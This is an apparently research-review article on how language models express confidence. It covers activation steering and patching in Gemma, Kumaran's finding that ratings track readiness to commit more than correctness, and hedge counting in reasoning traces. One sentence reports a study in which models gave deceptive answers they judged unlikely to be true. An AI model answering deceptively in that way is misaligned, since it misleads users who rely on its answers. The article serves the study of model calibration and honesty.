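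The activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, and the prompt doesn't mention a rating until after the line break. If Gemma computes its confidence only when asked for a rating, nothing at the line break should control the rating. If it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, the result could already be stored at the line break.

To steer the model's stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took the average activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". Adding this difference at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect, most strongly at layers 21–25. Steering also worked at the colon, but only at later layers, around 30–35. It had no effect at the token immediately after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

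The patching experiment first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so that Gemma no longer had the answer to judge. Its confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original layer 25 activations at only the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. Overwriting the line break's activations with an average disrupted the ratings only partly. The line break is therefore one route for the information behind the ratings, but probably not the only one.

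To test whether the restored activations described Gemma's confidence in its answer or only the answer itself, Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between different questions. When a question with a high confidence rating received activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, and the opposite swap raised the rating. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, so the activations carry some information about confidence that is separate from the particular answer.

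A transformer passes information between tokens through attention, and researchers can block chosen connections. For this test, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Token that receives information | Token that it can no longer read | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colon | Question and answer | about 10% | – |
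| Final colon | Token after the line break (control) | about 10% | – |
| Final colon | Line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break | Answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Blocking the colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so Gemma doesn't appear to evaluate the answer again when it gives a rating. The evidence fits a path from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With the original long prompt, however, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the more than a hundred tokens in between could pass the information on. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the last token of the answer changed half of the ratings, but only 20% changed when the line break alone could still attend to it.

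The stored information is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at identifying correct answers (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of the additional 38% may therefore reflect features that affect the rating but have little to do with whether the answer is right.

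The most useful result on formulaic expression may be that when Gemma rated the same answers twice, with the instructions in different places, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. The ratings evidently depended on the item, and the blocking experiments showed that they depended on the answer, which a word count of the question couldn't reproduce.

The line break played a similar role with numerical ratings, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B. Most tests of Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, also gave similar results, but overwriting the line break had no effect in that model, probably because the information was also spread through the written reasoning. Magistral put about 92% of its ratings in the top category, so even heavily concentrated ratings can come from a mechanism that responds to the answer.

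### How far the findings conflict

Miao and Ungar found that stated confidence was largely separate from accuracy, while Kumaran and colleagues found that it came from an automatic evaluation of the answer. These results are compatible, partly because the prompts differ. Miao and Ungar's rating-only prompt comes before any answer exists, so the model has no evaluation of it to store or read out. They also mainly studied smaller base models, whereas Gemma was trained to follow instructions.

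The two studies also measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues mostly tried to explain the rating, whether or not it was accurate. An evaluation of the answer can control the rating and still predict correctness poorly.

A good internal evaluation could also lose information before it reaches the output. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise confidence ratings in two 3-billion-parameter models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. In some cases this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, and they traced the difference to components mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in their map of the model eliminated 74–79% of that preference.

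Steering these components greatly improved calibration, but not always by making the ratings more informative. In Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, one setting reduced the calibration error from 0.570 to 0.063, and a stronger one reduced it to 0.020. But the stronger setting had a worse Brier score (0.161 compared with 0.146), which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score improves with calibration and with resolution, which is how well ratings separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones. Since calibration improved but the Brier score got worse, resolution must have fallen. The stronger setting corrected the overconfidence partly by making the ratings more alike.

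Estimates differ on how much useful information a better readout could recover. Miao and Ungar's gains suggest a lot, but they come from competition mathematics, where questions differ widely in difficulty and a probe can use those differences. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives a lower estimate. Just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, its activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in a recalibrated measure based on token probabilities. The two explained portions were largely independent, which suggests that each measure captures only some of the internal state. But the activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so even a perfect readout of them would have been a weak guide to errors.

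Cho and colleagues' results may explain part of the difference. Their probes did much better than output-based measures on questions that invite common misconceptions, but only about as well on ordinary questions. They also tested the probes on answers supplied by the dataset rather than the model's own. How much the activations reveal beyond the model's output seems to depend on the questions, and for ordinary ones it may be fairly little.

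### Hedges, refusals and scores in the same model

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared three ways for the model Qwen3-4B to express doubt about the same 450 short stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil must be in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the pencil could be in the red or the blue one. The model had to complete a sentence about the object's location, answer with the option of saying "I don't know", or rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

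When the story settled the question, the model consistently expressed certainty. When it didn't, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the sentences, 27% of the answers where it could abstain, and 80% of the ratings (counting anything below 5 as uncertain). If the model never expressed doubt about the settled stories, these figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93, 0.86 and 0.60 for distinguishing settled from unsettled stories. Its hedges were therefore highly content-sensitive, but its ratings were close to formulaic.

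The scores may look worse than they are, because the prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes/no question without first having it give one. A 5 could mean the model was certain that the story didn't settle the question.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's features, which are patterns of activity that an auxiliary network extracts from the activations. They ranked each feature by how strongly it distinguished the two kinds of story and how much it pushed the next word towards certainty or doubt. When they suppressed the 20 strongest uncertainty features, the model stopped hedging on stories where it had correctly hedged before. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features did not change the answers it had stated as certain. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features overrides it when the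 story leaves the question open.

Boosting the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and turned 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers into "I don't know". But it changed only 1 of 241 wrongly certain scores, because the model already gave the number 5 an average probability of 95%. This fits the idea that the model has useful internal information about uncertainty but its scores reflect it poorly, since the features that produce "might" barely affect the number. A model with formulaic scores therefore doesn't necessarily hedge formulaically. The evidence comes from one small model with its reasoning mode off and from stories that follow a few templates.

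### Doubt copied from a genre

Hedges can also be the more formulaic expressions. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early twentieth century. The model learned to continue texts and had no further training as an assistant.

They measured its internal uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when a text of $L$ tokens is more surprising to the model:

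$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(y_l\mid y_{<l})\Bigr).$$

The model's average perplexity was 31 for 92 descriptions of real historical events and 75 for 92 descriptions of invented ones. It was highest, at 133, for events that combined real people with invented deeds, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the emperor with the art of flying. The model had therefore learned which people and events belong together, not only how historical writing sounds.

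The model's text didn't show this uncertainty. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what real uncertainty would produce. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the training texts, where an official says "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed and confident answer. The model apparently learned the phrase as part of that kind of dialogue. Its hedges change with the question, but they follow the question's genre rather than the model's uncertainty.

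The difference between the two rates is only suggestive, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from seven stages of a single training run, which are not independent. Chen and colleagues also tested four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones. The English models used phrases of doubt in roughly 3–6% of replies, and the Japanese ones almost never did. No model's rate differed significantly between familiar and unfamiliar questions, although all the English models and the largest Japanese one assigned lower probability to invented history than to real history.

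Perplexity is an imperfect measure of doubt here because it measures how unexpected the prompt is, not how unsure the model is of its reply. Many of the historical prompts were openings of a chronicle, where "I do not know" would be out of place. Chen and colleagues conclude that models don't learn to express their uncertainty from text alone and need explicit training for it, but they didn't test such training. Their largest model had about 1.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

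## Confidence that follows the readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence can vary with the item and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about historical figures. It reports 90% confidence in the 50 answers that contain a famous name and 60% in the 50 that contain an obscure one, and it gets 30 right in each group. The AUROC of its reports for correctness is then 0.5. If the model also stood by every answer it rated 90% and withdrew every answer it rated 60%, the reports would perfectly predict which answers it stands by.

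Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's confidence ratings depend more on whether it is ready to stand by an answer than on whether the answer is right. He also led the work that traced Gemma's ratings to information stored just after the answer.

### Rating first, deciding later

Kumaran's test has two stages. In the first, a model answers a question. Then, in a separate request, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using one of ten verbal categories or, in another version, a number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentions abstaining. In the second stage, the model sees the question and answer again in a new request, without the rating, and either commits the answer to a user or abstains.

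The design comes from experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. There, the waiting is the measure of confidence. A model can also give a rating, so Kumaran could check what the rating predicts. His main measure is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The first term is the chance that an answer the model commits to has a higher rating than one it withholds. The second compares right and wrong answers in the usual way.

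Kumaran tested four models without written reasoning on SimpleQA questions converted to four-option multiple choice and on ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. He compared the models' category ratings with the token probability each model gave its chosen option, calibrated on other questions. The table gives the AUROC of both.

| | Rating: correctness | Rating: abstention | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention |
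|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA** | | | | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

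The median gap was 0.20 for numerical ratings, 0.13 for category ratings and 0.02 for token probabilities. The numerical figure excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which gave a confidence of 100 in 98.6% of its valid reports. Token probabilities did have a clear gap for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA, so the pattern isn't unique to ratings.

The standard prompt included a warning that it is better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for category ratings across the models was still 0.16. Removing the warning changed how often the models abstained much more than it changed the relation between ratings and decisions.

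Four reasoning models gave similar results on four benchmarks, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all the ratings were the same.

### How a cut-off produces a gap

A model's confidence ratings can predict abstention much better than they predict correctness, even if the model has no separate readiness to commit. The model could estimate its chance of being right and abstain whenever the estimate is too low. Suppose its ratings are perfectly calibrated estimates, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it abstains below 0.5. The ratings then predict abstention with an AUROC of 1. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong 30% of the time. The gap of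 0.17 is about the size that Kumaran found.

The size of the gap in this example depends on how sharp the cut-off is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its calibrated token probability was about 77%. Around that level, a 10-point increase in that probability lowered the abstention rate by about 12 points. With a slope that gradual, the ideal ratings in the example would have an AUROC of 0.83 for abstention too, and the gap would disappear. The real cut-off may be sharper, though, because token probability only approximates whatever the model relies on, and measurement error makes a threshold look more gradual than it is.

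### What remains after removing token probability

Kumaran accepts that the gap alone can't separate the two explanations, so he uses token probabilities to try to decide between them. For each model and dataset, he fits a straight line that predicts the rating from the token probability, then subtracts the prediction from the actual rating. He reasons that if a rating is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder is noise and should predict nothing. If the rating also contains a readiness to commit, the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness.

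When Kumaran removed the token probabilities from the category ratings, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting abstention and 0.49 for predicting correctness. On SimpleQA, the remainder kept 91% of the rating's power to predict abstention in Gemma 4 but only 17% in GPT-4o. When Kumaran instead removed the ratings from the token probabilities, what was left still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

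The results match his second explanation, but they also match the first. Write the rating as

$$r=z+e,$$

where $z$ is evidence about correctness and $e$ is everything else. In Kumaran's formal version of both explanations, $e$ has nothing to do with correctness, and the model abstains when $r$ falls below a threshold. The only difference is that $e$ stands for noise in one and readiness to commit in the other. Since $e$ is part of $r$, it affects abstention either way. If $z$ and $e$ are normally distributed with equal variance and the threshold is at the average rating, $e$ alone has an AUROC of 0.83 for abstention and 0.50 for correctness, even if it is pure noise.

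The analysis does rule out noise that affects only the rating. The model made its decision in a separate request that did not include its earlier rating, so a random error in choosing a category would not carry over. Something other than token probability must influence both the rating and the decision. That could be a readiness to commit or a repeated mistake about correctness. For example, a model might overestimate how likely any answer containing a famous name is to be correct, both when rating it and when making the decision.

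The remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in several cases, which Kumaran considers especially strong evidence against the noisy-estimate explanation. But when ratings cluster on a few values, arithmetic alone can push the AUROC below 0.5. If two answers have the same rating, the one with the higher token probability has a larger prediction subtracted from it, so its remainder is smaller. The remainder therefore ranks answers with the same rating in reverse order of token probability. The clearest case is Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, nearly all of which were 100. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.79 for correctness there, and the remainder's was 0.215, close to the 0.21 that an exact reversal would give. The same effect lowered the remainder's AUROC for abstention to 0.18, so it can't explain why the remainder usually predicts abstention, though it could hide some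 information about correctness.

Token probability is also an imperfect measure of the evidence. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this problem with a simulation of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. Their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats, controlling for the ratings left a false relationship 92% of the time. Similarly, controlling for token probability may leave evidence in a confidence rating that token probability didn't capture.

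Kumaran also controlled for whether each answer was right. In the models without written reasoning, the category ratings always kept at least about three-quarters of their power to predict abstention. The reasoning models' ratings usually did too, but Gemini 3 Flash's kept only 52% on SimpleQA and Qwen3's only 59% on MMLU-Pro. This control doesn't remove the problem, because a single right or wrong outcome is a noisy measure of how likely the answer was to be right. Token probability is an even weaker control in reasoning models, where it predicted correctness worse than the rating did in four of the seven combinations that had both measures.

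### Evidence from inside Gemma

Kumaran next trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, one to predict whether the answer was right and the other to predict whether the model would later abstain. On new SimpleQA questions, the best AUROC was about 0.66 for the correctness probe and 0.94 for the abstention probe (0.64 and 0.95 for Gemma 3). Gemma 4's abstention probe beat a combination of both kinds of rating and token probability by about 0.12, so the activations contain information about the decision that these outputs don't express.

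A difference between the two probes is unsurprising, because the decision comes from the model itself, while correctness depends partly on facts the model doesn't have. Gemma 4's decisions on SimpleQA were also only weakly related to correctness. It abstained after 14% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones, so a probe that predicted its decisions perfectly would still be nearly useless for finding errors.

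At the end of the question, before the answer options, the decision probe in Gemma 4 scored only 0.68. Kumaran concludes that the readiness to commit arises largely after the model has answered. But the later activations also reflect the options, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reading the options from that of choosing one. He also recorded the activations while the model read a prompt containing "Your previous answer", not while it was first answering.

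To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built a steering direction for high ratings in Gemma 4 and removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction for token probability. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. A direction specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate. In the earlier study, a direction based on token probability had moved Gemma 3's abstention rate between 7% and 67%.

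This steering result is good evidence that activations related to the ratings can affect the decision. It is weaker evidence that they represent a readiness to commit rather than an estimate of correctness, since changing either could change the decision. Kumaran compared the steering with no steering, not with steering in a random direction of the same size. He also did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, because the directions for ratings and token probability in that model were too similar to separate (cosine about 0.80).

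Even a probe trained to detect correctness can follow the answer a model keeps. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained such a probe on models' first answers and then applied it unchanged after a user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions on which the model repeated its mistake. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support, but the finding did not hold on new questions in four other models. Unlike the probe's reading, Qwen's stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy stayed level or improved, so it seems to have depended partly on the number of turns.

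### Two judgments from the same respondent

Ratings and decisions may also agree because Kumaran collected them in similar ways. Two measures can correlate partly because the same person answered both in the same kind of questionnaire, an effect survey researchers call common-method variance. The size of this effect is hard to predict. *From Willingness to Practice*, a survey of primary school teachers, attributed about 30% of the variation in its items to the method, while *Is Better Diet Quality Linked to Better Competitive Functioning?*, a survey of Chinese student athletes, attributed 2.1%.

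The rating and abstention prompts both begin by showing the model a question "together with an answer you previously provided", and both ask it to judge that answer. Token probability comes from the earlier step in which the model produced the answer. Ratings therefore share a method with the abstention decision, unlike token probabilities, which could explain some of the difference between the rating and token-probability gaps.

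*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that showing a model its earlier answer made it more confident and less likely to change that answer. If this boost is larger for some answers than for others, it could make ratings agree with decisions by raising both the rating and the chance of committing for the answers it boosts most. An equal boost to every answer would not have this effect.

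Kumaran used separate requests and different kinds of response, two remedies that survey researchers also use. *Put your feet up*, a survey about recovery after work, separated its main measures and gave them different response scales. Kumaran also did not mention abstention when asking for the rating. These steps reduce the problem, but the model still judges the same displayed answer twice. A stronger test would hide the earlier answer in the second stage and check whether the model gives it again. An investigator could also control for agreement among repeated samples as well as token probability. Ghosh and colleagues found sample agreement the most informative of the signals they compared, though it took about ten times as much computation.

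### What a diagnosis has to add

A confidence rating that followed only the readiness to commit would still contain some information about correctness, because the two are related. Every model in Kumaran's study abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every benchmark, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Among the models without written reasoning, the decision to commit or abstain, used as a two-level confidence rating, would have an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61. The category ratings did little better, at 0.52 to 0.64.

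Confidence ratings can be useful even when they predict abstention much better than correctness. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-oss-120B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.96 for abstention and 0.77 for correctness, and the latter was the highest of any reasoning model in the study. An investigator should report both figures, because good ratings can have a larger gap between the two than bad ratings do.

Stated doubt must vary across items to help find errors, but variation alone isn't enough. Even if the doubt matches the model's decisions to keep or withdraw answers, that can't show that it is related to correctness, because the same mistaken judgment could affect both.

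A more useful check is to take only the answers the model would commit to, since those are the ones a user sees, and test whether the higher-rated ones are right more often. Kumaran's results here are discouraging. In the models without written reasoning, the decision whether to commit accounted for 11–48% of the variance in category ratings. After controlling for that decision, correctness accounted for no more than 5%.

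Asking models about commitment and correctness separately may also help. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) found that models giving deceptive answers could rate them as easy to defend but unlikely to be true.

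## Doubt written in reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it answers, so some of its doubt appears before it has settled on an answer. Traces often contain phrases such as "wait", "maybe" and "let me check". These may mark a real problem, such as a sum that came out differently the second time, or they may be habitual. Developers often train models on traces that other models wrote. A model trained this way could learn where "wait" usually appears without learning to write it when its own working has gone wrong.

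A single "maybe" is also hard to interpret because later steps may settle the doubt. If a model writes "maybe it's 12", then substitutes 12 into the equation and shows that it fits, the answer is well supported despite the "maybe".

### Counting hedges against checks

In *SELFDOUBT* (April 2026), Pandey, Raghu and Pandey proposed a score that takes such checking into account. They first asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words people use when uncertain and 50 they use when testing an answer. They kept the words that most runs and most models produced, then chose the ten most typical of each kind. The hedges include "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", and the checking words include "check", "recheck" and "prove".

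Models have their own favourite phrases, so the next step builds separate lists for each model from 90 of its traces. It takes every phrase $g$ of one to three words that appears in at least nine traces and converts it to a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings are close together. It then compares the phrase with the average vectors of the original checking words and hedges:

$$\Delta(g)=\cos(g,c_{\text{verify}})-\cos(g,c_{\text{hedge}}).$$

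Phrases with clearly positive scores are listed as checks, and those with clearly negative scores as hedges. This sorting doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the researchers chose the cut-offs for each model after looking at the scores. When they tried cut-offs between 0.5 and 1.5 times the chosen values, the AUROC of the resulting measure varied by 12.6 points.

If a trace contains $h$ hedges and $v$ checks, its hedge-to-verify ratio is

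$$\text{HVR}=\frac{h}{v+1}.$$

Two invented traces about a train show how it works, using only the original words.

| Trace | Hedges | Checks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It leaves at 3:40 and perhaps takes 95 minutes. Maybe that makes 5:15. Seems right." | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "Maybe it arrives at 5:15. Let me check: 3:40 plus 95 minutes is 5:15. Recheck: 5:15 minus 95 minutes is 3:40." | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

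The ratio counts only words, so a model that wrote "let me check" and then checked nothing would lower its ratio as much as one that checked successfully.

The full SELFDOUBT score adds the model's stated confidence, $V$:

$$s=z(-\text{HVR})+z(V),$$

where $z$ converts each value to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that model. This gives rare reports a lot of weight. If a model says 95% nine times out of ten and 90% otherwise, a 90% is three standard deviations below its average.

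### What the absence of hedges shows

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro). Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4%) contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to the right answer, compared with about 80.5% overall.

The presence of a hedge is much less informative, since about 75% of the answers with at least one hedge in the trace were still right. As a yes-or-no signal, the absence of hedges would have an AUROC of about 0.63. The ratio, which also uses the number of hedges and checks, averaged 0.75 across the 21 combinations of model and dataset, as did stated confidence. The two together reached 0.79.

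One of the researchers examined the 54 wrong answers without hedges and attributed 30 to grading problems and 16 to ambiguous questions. Not counting these 46 as errors would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. The 99.4% isn't comparable with the 80.5%, because the researcher didn't check the wrong answers with hedges, some of which probably have the same problems.

The results also differ greatly between models.

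| Model | Text analysed | Traces without hedges | Accuracy of those traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

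Claude and Grok wrote 29% of all the traces but 60% of those without hedges. If they are more accurate than the other models, part of the 16-point gap reflects which model was answering. The average AUROC of 0.75 doesn't have this problem, because it comes from separate calculations for each model and dataset.

For Claude, Grok and Gemini, the researchers had only the providers' summaries of the reasoning traces, not the full traces. Hedges were absent from 35.4% of summaries and 17.7% of full traces. When a summary contains no hedges, the model may have written none, or the summary may have omitted them. A provider could therefore change the result by summarising traces differently, without changing the model. The ratio was also somewhat less informative on summaries (AUROC 0.73) than on full traces (0.77).

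Gemini's 0.9% is probably a poor measure of how often that model hedges. Gemini had the lowest cut-off for the list of hedges, which may have let in ordinary phrases that nearly every summary contains. Pandey and colleagues instead attribute the figure to very sparse summaries, but this is less likely because sparse summaries should contain fewer hedges. The comparison between the Qwen and GPT-OSS models is fairer because Qwen3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B had the same cut-off, as did the two larger models. Both Qwen models wrote far fewer traces without hedges than their GPT-OSS counterparts.

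### Longer traces and harder questions

A long trace has more room for hedges, so even random hedging can look informative. For example, a model might hedge at random, about twice per thousand words. If it writes 300 words per question on the easier half of the questions and gets 96% right, and writes 3,000 words per question on the harder half and gets 65% right, its overall accuracy is 80.5%. The chance of a trace without hedges is $e^{-0.6}$, or 55%, on the easier questions and $e^{-6}$, or 0.2%, on the harder ones. So 28% of its traces would contain no hedges, and 96% of those would lead to the right answer. This is almost exactly the SELFDOUBT result, even though this model's hedges depend on the question only through trace length.

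An investigator therefore has to compare hedges with trace length alone. The table averages the published AUROCs over the seven models.

| | BBH | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of hedges to checks | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Trace length | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ratio and stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The ratio did better than length on BBH and MMLU-Pro, so the random hedger can't explain the whole result. But BBH includes many kinds of task, such as film recommendation and word sorting, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, so a model could get a good score with a different formula for each task. On GPQA-Diamond, which is limited to science, the ratio had no advantage over length.

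Althoubi found one case in which counting hedges did not help predict correctness beyond what trace length already did. The number of hedges in Qwen3-8B's traces predicted correctness on the MATH-500 problems with an AUROC of 0.81. After he removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. His predictor of correctness, which combines six signals including length, gave hedging a weight close to zero in seven of eight models.

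This adjustment can overcorrect when hedges are rare. For Gemma 3 12B, it lowered the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.15, close to the 0.11 that exactly reversing the ranking by length would give. Ties between traces with no hedges probably explain the drop, as ties between ratings did when Kumaran removed token probability. Ties should matter less for Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning traces on these problems averaged more than 5,000 tokens.

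*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of a reasoning trace becomes a useful signal of uncertainty after reasoning training, and that this holds after adjusting for difficulty. Althoubi disagrees about the role of training. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 in all eight of his models, and the highest figure came from Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training. He attributes the difference to the answer format. Across his datasets, length scored 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple choice.

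This may also explain why hedges seemed to add information beyond trace length in the SELFDOUBT tests but not on MATH-500. The SELFDOUBT questions were mostly multiple choice, where length is a weaker signal of error, so hedges can add more. Even where wrong answers have longer traces on average, length is a poor guide to whether any one answer is wrong. In *U-Space*, the typical wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the typical right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped heavily.

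Difficulty is another possible confound, because a hard question may produce more hedges and more errors in every model. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, therefore compared right and wrong attempts at the same item. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, Wang found 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters in wrong traces than in right ones, after controlling for item, model and trace length. The list of hedges included "wait", "actually" and "hmm".

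This is some evidence that hedges reflect more than length and general difficulty. But Wang had only one trace per model for each puzzle, so he was comparing attempts by different models rather than repeated attempts by the same model. The models also failed most of the puzzles. On a set of relational reasoning problems, wrong traces were more repetitive than correct ones but showed no clear difference in hedging.

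### Comparing each step with the model's confidence

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (June 2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues asked whether the wording of a trace matches the model's intrinsic confidence as the reasoning proceeds. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines, had another model score how decisive each step sounded, and compared these scores with three estimates of that confidence.

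DeepConf measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour one next token over the alternatives. RCC combines the probabilities of the tokens in a step with activations that link that step to the previous one, and carries forward some of the earlier confidence. For the sampling estimate, the researchers restarted the model just before a step, drew ten continuations and calculated the share that agreed with the original step.

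The study covered seven models and five datasets, from olympiad mathematics to legal reasoning, but only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, answered all five. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a small model trained on the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The two models' average faithfulness (cMFG\*) was between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the estimate. Since a model that always uses the same hedge can score about 0.75, these averages can't show whether the wording varied with confidence.

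The correlations are more useful, but they depend on which estimate is used. A trace's average decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf and only 0.10 with the sampling estimate. The wording is therefore clearly content-sensitive when measured against DeepConf, but close to formulaic when measured against the sampling estimate.

Both measures have limitations. Algebra sounds more decisive than reflective prose and leaves less choice of next token, so a mixture of the two could produce a correlation between how confident the text sounds and DeepConf. The sampling estimate measures whether the model would take the same step again, not whether the step is right. On a story question about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer after three steps with a sampling confidence of 1.00, while DeepSeek-R1-8B reached the right answer after 147 steps with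 a sampling confidence of 0.54.

The confidence estimates can disagree even about the same trace. QwQ-32B correctly answered a legal question with an average decisiveness of 0.57. Its confidence was 0.68 according to DeepConf, 0.73 according to RCC and 0.88 according to sampling, which gave faithfulness scores of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.62 respectively. According to RCC, models sounded less sure than they were in 65% of all examples and surer in 27%. According to sampling, sounding less sure and sounding surer were almost equally common.

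### What reasoning training does to the wording

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The table shows the results on graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA.

| | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 800 |
| Llama, trained on traces | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 7,300 |
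| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on traces | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 8,100 |

Training made both models sound far more hesitant. Llama's confidence rose slightly on both estimates. Qwen's fell on one estimate, but by much less than its decisiveness, and did not fall on the other. This strongly suggests that the models copied much of the hesitation from DeepSeek-R1 as a style. However, both estimates depend on token probabilities, so a model that has learned to write "wait" may give that word a high probability and look confident while its answer is still in doubt.

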